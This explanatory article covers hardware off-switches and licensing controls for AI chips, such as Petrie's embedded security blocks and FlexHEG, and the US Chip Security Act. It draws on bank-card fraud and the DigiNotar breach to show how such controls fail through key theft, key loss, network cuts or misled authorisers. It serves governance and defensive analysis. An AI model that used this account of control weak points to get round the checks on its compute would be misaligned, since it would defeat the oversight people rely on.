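# Where shutdown and control mechanisms for AI fail when the cryptography is sound

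## What is a cryptographically gated AI control, and what does sound cryptography guarantee?

A cryptographically gated control is a limit or off-switch whose action on a system depends only on whether someone has presented a valid digital signature or secret. Such controls already determine which software a phone will load. AI governance researchers have proposed building them into the specialised chips that train and run AI models, so that a chip works only while an outside body keeps approving its use, or only within rules that body has set. A related idea is a halt order that only certain key-holders can issue.

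Advanced chips attract this attention because they are physical objects that very few companies can make, while anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it across the world. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) estimates that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule limited to them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

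Much of the engineering work on these proposals concerns attackers who open up the chip or break the cipher. But banks, card networks and websites have used the same kinds of keys and signatures for decades, and many of their publicly documented failures happened without anyone breaking the cryptography. Those failures are the best available guide to how an AI control of this kind might fail when its cipher holds, and understanding them requires a few basic concepts.

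### Keys, signatures and the people who hold them

Cryptography uses keys, which are very large numbers. In symmetric cryptography, two parties share one secret key, and either can use it to scramble a message or to check that the other party wrote it. Public-key cryptography uses a matching pair of keys: a signing key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner gives to anyone who wants it.

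Signing is a calculation. The owner's computer takes a message and the signing key and produces a further number, the signature. A second calculation takes the message, the signature and the public key and returns one of two answers, valid or invalid. With *sk* for the signing key, *pk* for the public key, *m* for the message and *s* for the signature:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = valid.

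If one character of *m* is altered, the second calculation returns "invalid". Unlike an ink signature, *s* depends on the message, so nobody can reuse it on a different document. Anyone with the public key can check signatures, but the key gives no practical help in making them.

A public key is useful only to someone who knows whose it is. On the web, that information comes from a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website or software publisher. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate, and browser makers decide which CAs their browsers accept. If an unauthorised person obtains the matching private key, the CA can revoke the certificate, declaring it untrustworthy before it expires.

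Anyone who copies a signing key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's, from anywhere. Organisations therefore keep valuable keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs messages without releasing it. An HSM protects well against copying, but much less well against a person who can send it messages to sign, whether with their own permission or someone else's.

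Some organisations also split the authority to sign. Under a quorum rule, an action is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key-holders approve it. A thief then needs *k* keys, while the loss of *n* − *k* + 1 keys leaves the remaining holders unable to act. Raising *k* therefore gives more protection against theft but increases the risk of deadlock. With three of five, a thief needs three keys, and losing three prevents any action. With five of five, a thief needs every key, but losing one prevents any action.

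### Petrie's embedded off-switch, step by step

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one gated control in enough detail to follow from end to end. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, across an AI chip. Each one works independently and goes through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, 128 bits long.
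2. The nonce travels out to the authoriser, the body whose approval the chip needs. It probably goes by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs that nonce with its signing key. The result is a licence.
4. The licence travels back to the block, which checks it against a public key built into its own wiring. A valid licence raises a counter, the usage allowance, by a set amount.
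5. The counter falls by one with every operation that the block permits. At zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

That part of the work has to be essential to the chip's operation. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that routes packets of data left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the switch stops working, data is misrouted and the whole computation comes out wrong. The counter also starts from zero each time the chip powers on, so a chip that someone unplugs and takes elsewhere has no allowance when it restarts.

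The nonce is there to prevent reuse. Without it, an owner could save one genuine licence and present it every day for ever. Because each licence fits one nonce only, an old licence would help only if the block happened to generate the same number again. Petrie works out the odds for a million chips that take two licences per block per day over five years. The total comes to about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any of them is around 10⁻²⁵. (That total fits 10,000 blocks per chip; the footnote lists 1,000, which would make the chance smaller still.)

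The circuitry takes up little space on a chip. The signature check uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a long-established public-key method, and engineers have built ECDSA circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a block needs roughly 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip. Each block holds only a public key, so someone who scans the chip under a microscope would find no useful secret.

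The main adversary Petrie considers is a clandestine project with a budget of about a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A state that physically possesses the chips is harder to defend against. The design relies on either adversary having to repeat the attack on every chip, whereas someone attacking a computer system usually needs to succeed only once. On each chip, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

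Petrie also avoids relying on a single algorithm. A chip could carry several kinds of block, including some that use symmetric keys and some that use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence would reveal 50 bits selected by the nonce. Half the secret would be revealed after about a hundred licences, which is more than enough for five years of monthly renewals. A forger would then need about 2²⁵ guesses, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

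This redundancy exists only within the chip. Ten thousand blocks that check signatures against the same public key will all accept a licence signed with the matching private key, whoever holds it. Petrie addresses this separately, as a weakness of the system around the chip.

### Licences, signed firmware and stop orders

An expiring licence is an allowance that runs out unless someone renews it. It belongs to a wider family that O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, which they treat as a future option for when the risks of AI development warrant it or for dealings with less trusted actors. Petrie chooses expiry because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that sits in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

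A manufacturer can instead build a device to accept only firmware, the low-level software that runs it, with the right signature. Whoever controls that signature can then write rules into the firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research funder ARIA, takes this idea furthest. In its proposal, called FlexHEG, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions pass on their way in and out. The guarantee processor's firmware could cap the computing power used to train a model, require a current licence for computations above some threshold, or halt a training run when the model scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could be given the power to set these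 rules.

A FlexHEG device would also need new firmware at regular intervals, such as every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the chip. The rule-setters could change the interval. Each update therefore works like an expiring licence, and whoever controls the updates also decides the rules.

For physical security, FlexHEG relies on a sealed enclosure, while Petrie's design relies on redundant blocks with no shared enclosure. If someone tampers with a FlexHEG enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the chip uses to sign claims about its own use. It could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that one sealed enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but creates a single point of failure.

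A stop order is a message that tells a running system to halt. Authorised staff sign it, and the receiving machine checks the signature and shuts down. Stop orders suit a data centre with a cooperative operator and a working connection, but an adversary can defeat them just by keeping the message from arriving.

Any of these controls can leave a system running when it should halt (a failure to stop) or halt a system that should run (a wrongful stop). Petrie counts both as security problems, because the blocks must prevent unauthorised use and nobody should be able to exploit them to shut out legitimate users. Which failure a given mishap causes depends on the form of control.

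| Form of control | No message arrives | A thief copies the signing key | The holder loses the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | The system halts when its allowance runs out | The thief can keep it running: failure to stop | Nobody can renew the licence: wrongful stop |
| Signed firmware | The system runs under its old rules, up to the update deadline if there is one | The thief can loosen the rules or tighten them: either failure | Nobody can change the rules, and a deadline turns this into a wrongful stop |
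| Stop order | The system keeps running | The thief can halt it at will: wrongful stop | Nobody can halt it: failure to stop |

If licences are used, a stolen key can lead to a failure to stop, and a lost key to a wrongful stop. With stop orders, theft can lead to a wrongful stop and loss to a failure to stop. A designer who worries mainly about a runaway system will lean towards licences, because the system halts when no new licence arrives. However, it also halts whenever a lost key, broken cable or absent official prevents renewal, disrupting any hospital or bank that depends on it.

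### The weak points outside the chip

Petrie lists three ways the system around the chip could fail: theft of the authorisation keys, their deletion, and network disruption.

Theft of the signing key is the most serious risk for anyone who wants the switch to work. A thief can issue unlimited valid licences and bypass the mechanism completely without touching a chip. Petrie proposes hardware security modules, strict limits on physical access, a quorum of independent parties, and different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key unlocks only one batch.

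An attacker could also destroy every copy of the signing key. No one could then make another licence, and the chips would become permanently useless because the public key is part of the silicon and can't be replaced. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, again with HSMs and guarded buildings. Each extra copy makes total loss less likely but gives thieves another target. Encrypting the backups helps, but someone must then protect the encryption key from both theft and loss.

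Disrupting the network requires no access to keys. If chips cannot send nonces out or receive licences, their allowances run down. Petrie would make licences last long enough (for instance, days) for engineers to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device.

The longer a licence lasts, the longer a chip can keep running after the authoriser decides to stop it. If a licence covers a week's work and the authoriser decides on Monday that a chip must halt, the chip may run until the following Monday. A one-day licence cuts the wait to a day but requires seven times as many successful exchanges. No licence length removes both problems, and the right one depends on whether a week of unauthorised running or a week-long outage would do more harm.

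Long licences also do not help after a restart. The allowance resets to zero at power-on and old licences do not match the new nonces, so a data centre recovering from a power cut needs new licences from the authoriser immediately. A storm that cut the power may also have taken down the network. Starting at zero protects against chip theft, but it makes wrongful stops more likely after a power cut.

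### What exists and what is still a proposal

Parts of this machinery are already in ordinary products. Secure boot, in which a processor checks the signature on its start-up software before running it, is standard on phones and most personal computers. Intel has sold server processors with some features that stay off until the customer buys an activation, under the name Intel On Demand. These products show that a chip can withhold a function until it receives a valid authorisation, but they do not give an outside regulator any control over whether the chip keeps working.

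Off-switches for AI chips exist only as designs. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-chip metering, the category that includes Petrie's blocks and FlexHEG, is on the third step, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The H100 has counters that track how many operations it performs, but firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a control that someone wants to evade.

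Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of FlexHEG is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security. Time may be the harder constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough chips in use to have them. On that estimate, if work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have them between about 2032 and 2034.

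The Chip Security Act, the US proposal nearest to becoming law, deals with where chips are. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips that go abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. It must detect diversion but need not halt the chip.

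It need not involve cryptography either. On-site audits would qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, which gives a smuggler time to move things. The bill's other options include company attestations and signals, or pings, from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to that group, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster added that they never put this in writing.

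The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence package. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed to join the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring.

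Nvidia had already acted on its own, announcing on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to combat GPU smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Tracking a chip and gating it are separate policies, but their engineering overlaps. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a FlexHEG device could block a chip that fails to prove it is near a trusted landmark, which would make a location report a condition for running.

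### What a valid signature proves

A signature scheme is sound if an attacker who has the public key, and can obtain genuine signatures on any number of messages they choose, still cannot produce a valid signature on a message the key-holder has not signed. The definition assumes the attacker has a realistic amount of computing power, and it allows a chance of success too small to matter. For Petrie's chip, this means an owner who collects old licences for years is no nearer to forging one for a fresh nonce.

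In 2026 it seems reasonable to assume that well-studied cryptographic algorithms are sound, with a reservation about chips that must last for years. No one has proved that the mathematical problem beneath ECDSA is hard; confidence in it comes from decades of failed attempts to solve it quickly. A large enough quantum computer would solve it, so Petrie lists quantum computers among the ways an attacker might forge licences. A better algorithm for ordinary computers would do the same damage, whether a mathematician or an AI system found it, and AI's recent progress in mathematics makes that possibility harder to dismiss. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published its first signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. Software can switch to them through an update, but a block with ECDSA in its wiring cannot, so Petrie wants some blocks on each chip to use quantum-resistant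 methods and some to use no cryptography.

Even when the cryptography is sound, a valid signature shows only that a particular key was used, not that the person who used it acted honestly or freely. A licence signed by an authoriser who was bribed or threatened passes the same check as any other. Petrie does not address how authorisers reach their decisions, and says only that they might be domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement. That omission is reasonable in a paper about circuits, but a government that adopted the design would have to settle the question before it issued the first licence.

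An honest authoriser can still be badly informed. In Petrie's main design, the authoriser signs a random number, which carries no information about where the chip is, who has it or what it will compute. The authoriser has to learn these facts elsewhere, quite possibly from the owner who wants the licence. Petrie mentions licences tied to particular models or workloads as future work. These would put more of the relevant facts into the signed message, but someone would still have to judge whether the workload was safe, and the signature would be valid even if they judged wrongly.

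The authoriser also has to be reachable, because sound cryptography prevents anyone else from signing in their place. If the people with the keys are asleep, under arrest or cut off from the network, Petrie's chip uses up its allowance and halts, while a system that waits for a stop order keeps running.

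## How did cash machines and bank cards fail when their ciphers held?

A cash machine is a gated system of the kind described above, because it pays out only when someone presents the right secret. Banks began protecting these machines with cryptography in the 1970s, and by the early 1990s only governments used more of it. Governments kept quiet about their failures. Banks tried to do the same, but their customers could sue, and one lawsuit led to a detailed public account of the banks' failures. Ross Anderson, then a research student at Cambridge, published it as *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993).

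In 1992, hundreds of people sued banks and building societies in the High Court in London to recover money, much of it for cash withdrawals they said they had never made. They hired Anderson as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read statements from plaintiffs and other victims, and searched the literature. He could also draw on his work designing cryptographic equipment for the financial sector in the 1980s. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, Anderson (2015) later put the case at 2,000 people suing 13 banks for £2 million, or about £1,000 each.

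Evidence of this kind can establish that a fraud happened, and how, but it is a poor guide to how common the fraud was. Anderson learned of cases because somebody had complained, confessed or gone on trial, so his sample omits unnoticed thefts and banks that had no trouble. He was working for one side. He also withheld some material for legal reasons and left many of the banks unnamed, which made their stories hard for others to check. His conclusion that most frauds came from errors of implementation and management therefore describes the cases he had found. Some support came from outside the sample in April 1993, when a senior scientist from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, heard Anderson present some of the results at a workshop and told the same workshop that the great majority of security failures arose in the details of implementation.

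### One key behind every PIN

Most cash machines used some variant of a system that IBM had developed. The bank did not pick a customer's personal identification number (PIN) at random. It calculated the PIN from the account number, using a secret called the PIN key and a published cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Anderson's example runs as follows:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Account number | 8807012345691715 |
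| PIN key | FEFEFEFEFEFEFEFE |
| Account number encrypted with DES under the PIN key | A2CE126C69AEC82D |
| The same result in decimal digits | 0224126269042823 |
| Natural PIN (the first four digits) | 0224 |
| Offset | 6565 |
| PIN the customer types | 6789 |

DES produces a hexadecimal number, which uses the letters A to F as well as the ten digits. To get digits that a customer could type, the bank replaced A with 0, B with 1 and so on up to F with 5. It then added an offset, which let customers choose their own PIN but did nothing for security. For example, adding the offset 6565 to 0224 gives the PIN 6789.

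The cipher was public and account numbers were not secret, so security depended on keeping the PIN key secret. Anyone who held that key could work out the natural PIN for any account and forge a matching card. Petrie's chip depends on its signing key in the same way.

The bank's computers needed the PIN key all day to check withdrawals, so the bank could not lock it in a vault. The bank also had to get the key into its cash machines. The usual method relied on dual control, a rule that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. Two officials each carried half of a "terminal key" to the branch on paper and typed their half into the machine. The bank's central computer then sent the PIN key, encrypted under that terminal key. The industry's stated goal was to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two bank employees colluded.

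Not all the ciphers were good. Some banks still used home-made algorithms, and for five years one network with over forty member banks disguised its data only by adding a constant to it, without any of them objecting. Even DES was becoming weak, and researchers at a Canadian bank estimated that about £30,000 of specialist computer time would find one of the keys that protected traffic between banks. But thieves rarely exploited these weaknesses. Anderson listed many technical weaknesses in banks' encryption products and knew of only two that had led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as implementation failures.

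### Staff, security modules and ignored warnings

Many of the thefts involved employees. Banks in the English-speaking world dismissed about 1% of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons, often petty theft. Anderson estimated that a bank that had 50,000 employees and issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect staff to steal them about twice every working day. That rate equals 500 dismissals a year over about 250 working days, which would mean every dismissal was for card theft, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

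One such thief, a clerk, issued himself an extra card on the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200, or £8,600 in all. The withdrawals did not appear on her statements because of a quirk in how the bank's system compiled them. When she complained, the bank refused to believe her and harassed her. It identified the clerk only because he felt guilty and confessed.

Dual control worked when managers enforced it. At one bank, three departments cooperated to keep two people in charge of unissued cards and PINs, and annual losses stayed low. Then a protégé of the deputy managing director sent a circular abolishing the rule to cut costs, and losses rose tenfold. Managers in the affected departments knew, but would not risk their careers by objecting.

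The technical defence against dishonest staff was the security module, an early form of HSM that Anderson described as "basically a PC in a safe". With one installed, the bank's programmers saw keys and PINs only in encrypted form. Visa and Mastercard expected the banks on their cash machine networks to use one. In the United States at least 1,000 member banks ran their own processing centres, but only 300 of those centres had installed security modules by late 1990, according to the salesmen Anderson asked. Some banks thought them too expensive or too troublesome to install, and others would buy only from IBM, which had no comparable module on sale until 1990.

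Elsewhere the encryption ran as ordinary software, and a systems programmer could find the PIN key without much effort. Buying a module later did not fully solve the problem, because programmers found the key so useful for tracking down faults that they tended to still know it years later. At one bank, technicians discovered that they could calculate real customers' PINs on their test equipment. Some sold this service to local criminals, and the bank never sent its customers new cards.

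Where banks did own modules, the people handling them often undermined their protection. One bank stored its modules' master keys on two memory chips, which two people were supposed to keep apart. The staff had changed since anyone last needed the chips, nobody knew the procedure, and a maintenance engineer ended up with both. He could have forged cards, or taken the chips away and shut down every cash machine the bank had. The same lapse therefore exposed the bank to both fraudulent withdrawals and the refusal of legitimate ones.

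Branch managers were happy to hand their halves of a terminal key to the engineer because they disliked standing around while he worked, and many of the older ones thought using a keyboard was beneath them. Other banks kept keys in open correspondence files, including keys for SWIFT, the interbank messaging network that thieves later used to rob Bangladesh Bank.

Anderson blamed much of this on poor design psychology. Busy staff cut corners and strictly followed only the rules whose purpose they could see. A branch manager and an accountant who shared the keys to the safe understood that this made it pointless to take either one's family hostage, but nobody had given them an equally plain reason to guard a slip of paper with digits on it.

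A live module also returned an error code, such as "key parity error", if a programmer experimented with it, but few banks had written software to pass that code to someone who could act on it. Secrecy could also hide a fault. A programming error at one small institution gave every customer the same PIN, and nobody noticed for a long time because strict handling rules kept employees from seeing any PIN but their own.

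Anderson concluded that most banks did not seem to have met the goal of making fraud require two people to collude. He called the equipment makers' threat model "completely wrong" and thought they had erred by borrowing their ideas from the military. They designed against an enemy with the skills of a government signals agency, and they assumed that their customers could build secure systems from the parts they bought, or would hire people who could.

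### Who paid, and what the banks never learned

Banks could have discovered many of these faults from their customers' complaints, but whether they did depended partly on who had to pay for disputed transactions. In the United States, a court believed a customer over the bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed transaction unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. False claims cost the average bank an estimated $15,000 a year, but the rule also gave banks a reason to spend money on cryptography and cameras.

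British banks maintained that their systems were never at fault. They told people who reported "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card. In 1985, a teenage girl in Ashton-under-Lyne pleaded guilty to stealing £40 from her father after her lawyers told her she had no defence. The supposed theft was later found to be a clerical error at the bank. Police in Sheffield charged one of their sergeants over a withdrawal on a card he had confiscated, and suspended him for almost a year. His colleagues cleared him by tracing the woman who had used the machine next.

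The banks argued that a computer fault would produce bad transactions at random all over the country. Most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks blamed careless customers. But a thief on the staff of the local branch would also use machines near the victim's home, so complaints about staff theft made the banks more confident in their systems.

Anderson thought that staff had more reason to steal when they knew nobody would believe the victim, and that without central records of complaints, nobody could monitor the pattern of fraud. The official estimates of the error rate show how little anyone knew. In June 1992 the responsible minister said that at most two of the three million daily transactions went wrong, or 1 in 1.5 million. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the official estimate rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000.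 Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. Someone who uses a cash machine every week for 50 years would have about one chance in 600 of ever meeting an error at the minister's rate, and about one in four at Anderson's.

His American evidence complicates the argument about liability, though he does not remark on it. The 700 or so processing centres without security modules were in the United States, where banks did pay for disputed withdrawals. Having to pay did not make the banks buy the recommended protection, but it did mean that losses appeared in the accounts of organisations that could count them and act on the cause, which was not the case in Britain.

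In Britain, one of the criminals whose methods Anderson had studied went to prison for six and a half years, but most of the customers who lost money never got a refund.

### Chip and PIN

Between 2003 and 2005 British banks introduced cards with chips, under the EMV standards, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. Each chip holds a secret key, shared with the bank that issued the card, and uses it to compute a code from the details of each payment. A thief who copies the card's magnetic strip does not get the key.

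The new system also changed who paid for disputed payments. The merchant bore the loss if the customer had signed, and the customer bore it if someone had entered a PIN. The industry called this the "liability shift". *Chip and PIN is Broken*, a 2010 Cambridge paper by Steven Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, including Anderson, objected that the shift protected the banks from the consequences of their own design.

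Their paper described a gap between the part of the EMV protocol that checks the customer's PIN and the part that proves to the bank that the card has approved the payment. The shop's terminal and the card each kept a partial record of how the customer had been identified, but the protocol gave neither the merchant nor the bank a complete, reliable account. A terminal could record a correct PIN, and print "Verified by PIN" on the receipt, when the card had not checked the PIN. The researchers confirmed this on live terminals at three sites.

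Every cipher in the system worked as intended. Banks were already planning to issue cards with stronger authentication, but Murdoch and colleagues showed that these would have the same flaw. Replacing the payment code with a full digital signature would not have helped either, because the flaw came from information missing from the authenticated message. Petrie's licence has a comparable limit because it leaves out the workload.

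The size of the specification helps explain why the flaw survived so long. The core EMV documents ran to 707 pages, with 2,126 more on testing and 810 in Visa's public extensions, and no single section set out the protocol or the threats it was meant to resist. To confirm the flaw, the researchers had to establish fourteen facts, three of which appeared in no document and could be settled only by experiment. In a blog post quoted in Schneier's *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against Chip and PIN* (2010), Anderson complained that none of the many specifications was responsible for listing the checks a bank's computers should make, and that hundreds of card issuers had independently got them wrong.

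Two researchers studying EMV for internet payments had warned in 1999 that nobody could reliably tell whether the PIN check had taken place. British banks may have had the data to notice a mismatch, because the national standard required shop terminals to send both records. Industry experts disagreed about whether the data arrived intact, but the tests at live terminals showed that issuers were not catching such mismatches.

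The UK Cards Association, the industry's trade body, replied that the method would "never present a real threat to our customers' cards". According to Skinner (2010), it argued that a thief would need the customer's card, and that anyone who had the card could choose simpler frauds at much less risk. Anderson's 2015 review gives this argument some support. It describes another attack on chip cards, which his group had shown on television in 2007 and which criminals seemed never to have used because copying magnetic strips was still so easy. But the reply did not help customers whose banks treated a PIN record as proof of negligence. MoneySavingExpert (2010) quoted Anderson's complaint that the ombudsman had supported the banks and that regulators were "too eager to believe" them.

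Murdoch and colleagues had seen how such disputes went. In 2009 a government-approved adjudicator relied on the words "Verified by PIN" on a receipt to find a customer liable. In another case the bank insisted that its records showed PIN use, but the customer obtained the merchant's receipts, which happened to include the terminal's technical data. The data showed that the shop had accepted a signature, and the customer got a refund. Few customers have such evidence. Banks commonly kept transaction logs for only 120 days, and they often destroyed a disputed card or told the customer to do so.

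The industry was slow to fix the flaw. In December 2010 the UK Cards Association's chair, Melanie Johnson, wrote to Cambridge University asking it to remove a student's thesis on the flaw from its website. The association called the thesis a "blueprint for building a device" to exploit the loophole, according to iTnews' *Bank lobby warns Cambridge over IT security thesis*. Anderson rejected the complaint in *A Merry Christmas to all Bankers* on his group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, and added that Barclays cards now resisted the attack in shops that banked with Barclays. According to his 2015 review, Barclays blocked the attack in July 2010 but stopped that December, and by 2015 only HSBC seemed to block it in Britain.

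He attributed this mainly to the structure of the industry. EMV involved more than a hundred vendors, 20,000 banks and millions of merchants. Merchants' banks had little incentive to fix a flaw when somebody else bore the cost, so the banks that had issued the cards had to do the work.

### Two technology cycles later

Twenty-two years after his first survey, Anderson found that systems had become more complicated, which gave people more ways to make mistakes, and more global, which meant that more firms could make them. Certification had not helped much. His group found it trivial to tap the terminals where shoppers typed their PINs, even though these had passed an official security evaluation and should have cost $25,000 each to defeat.

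The group also found a fault in the random numbers that are supposed to make each payment unique, much as a nonce does in Petrie's design. In a log of disputed withdrawals from Majorca in 2011, 17 of the number's 32 bits never changed, and the other 15 counted upwards and started again every three minutes. Half of the cash machines the researchers then tested also used counters. A code computed over a predictable number is mathematically valid, but it no longer proves that the card was present at the time of the payment.

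Fraud did not keep falling as the banks had hoped. British losses on cards, cheques and online banking fell from £563.1 million in 2004 to £491.2 million in 2006, while the banks were introducing the chips. They then climbed to £704.3 million in 2008, dropped to £410.6 million in 2011 and rose again in 2012. Lost and stolen cards became less profitable for criminals, who turned to telephone and internet purchases, where no shop terminal reads the chip.

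### Where the losses come from now

British banks now publish the kind of central record that did not exist in 1993. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body UK Finance, divides losses by whether the account holder approved the payment. A third party makes the payment in an unauthorised fraud, while in an authorised fraud, usually called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives the account holder into sending the money.

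| United Kingdom | Authorised by a deceived customer | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in 2025 | £576.4m | £703.4m |
| Change on 2024 | +19% | −5% |
| Cases in 2025 | 248,070 | 3,814,128 |
| Average loss per case | about £2,320 | about £184 |
| Losses, first half of 2026 | £316m | £343.5m |
| Change on first half of 2025 | +22% | −2% |

Deceived customers accounted for 35% of all losses in 2020, 45% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figures come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

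Losses can count as "unauthorised" even when nobody defeated the technology. The largest unauthorised category in 2025, at £423.5 million, was remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal buys something with stolen card details. Banks try to prevent it with one-time passcodes, but UK Finance notes that criminals commonly trick customers into revealing them. Another £109.8 million came from lost and stolen cards, typically taken by low-tech means such as distraction thefts. The share of losses that depend on fooling someone must therefore be higher than 45%, though UK Finance does not say how much of the unauthorised total began with deception.

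Counterfeit cards, the problem that chips were designed to solve, cost £4.7 million in 2025, less than 0.4% of the total and down from £36.9 million in 2016. Even these losses are not evidence that the chip's cryptography failed, because criminals copy the magnetic strip and generally use the fake card in countries that have not yet adopted chips.

The rest of Europe shows a similar pattern. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to Banco de España's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud*, which summarises a study by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. That was only about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion, and criminals had manipulated the payer in more than half of that, by value, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit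 €2.5bn* (2025).

European law requires most electronic payments to pass strong customer authentication, which combines at least two proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. It is effective against the frauds it was designed to stop. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* puts card fraud 17 times higher when the recipient is outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement does not apply. But a customer deceived by a criminal will complete the authentication for them.

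Who bears these losses still varies. Across the EEA, customers bore around 85% of losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Britain has moved closer to the rule that American banks faced in 1993. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse deceived customers, usually up to £85,000, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025). In the first year they returned 88% of covered losses. UK Finance now wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost, since 58% of APP fraud cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% on telecoms networks.

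## How do signing keys get lost, copied or badly made?

Many of the banks in Anderson's survey guarded their keys carelessly. Certificate authorities have more reason to be careful, because their business is selling signatures, and browser makers accept those signatures only from companies that keep their keys in HSMs and pass outside audits. Some have still lost control of their keys, and so has Microsoft, whose signing keys protect government email.

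### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar, a small Dutch CA, sold certificates to websites and supplied many of those the Dutch government used for its online services. It kept its signing keys in HSMs, and activating the keys required a smart card. Its CA servers stood in a room shielded against stray radio emissions.

At the end of August 2011, DigiNotar asked the Dutch security firm Fox-IT to investigate a break-in. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach* (2011), and its fuller account, *Black Tulip* (2012), describe a company that had protected its shielded server room much better than its network. The servers in that room could be reached from the company's management network. They all belonged to one Windows domain, so one administrator's username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak enough to guess. The public web servers ran outdated software.

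The intruder entered DigiNotar's network through its web servers on 17 June, moved deeper into the network, and from 10 July used the certificate authority servers to sign false certificates. Fox-IT counted 531, for names that included Google, Skype, the Tor anonymity network and the CIA. The intruder didn't need to copy a key, because he or she could send certificates to the hardware security modules to sign. Fox-IT found signs that DigiNotar had left some keys active so that its servers could publish revocation lists automatically.

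DigiNotar noticed fairly quickly, when a routine check on 19 July turned up certificates that matched nothing in its own records. It revoked the ones it found but missed one for Google. It also hired a security firm, but did not tell the browser makers, the government or the public.

From 4 August somebody used that certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Fox-IT measured the scale from DigiNotar's server logs. Browsers check with a CA whether a certificate is still valid, and the server had logged checks on the false one from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them Iranian. An Iranian user exposed the fraud in late August. His copy of Chrome had a built-in list of Google's real keys, so it warned him, and he posted the warning on a Google help forum. By then DigiNotar had known of the break-in for about 40 days.

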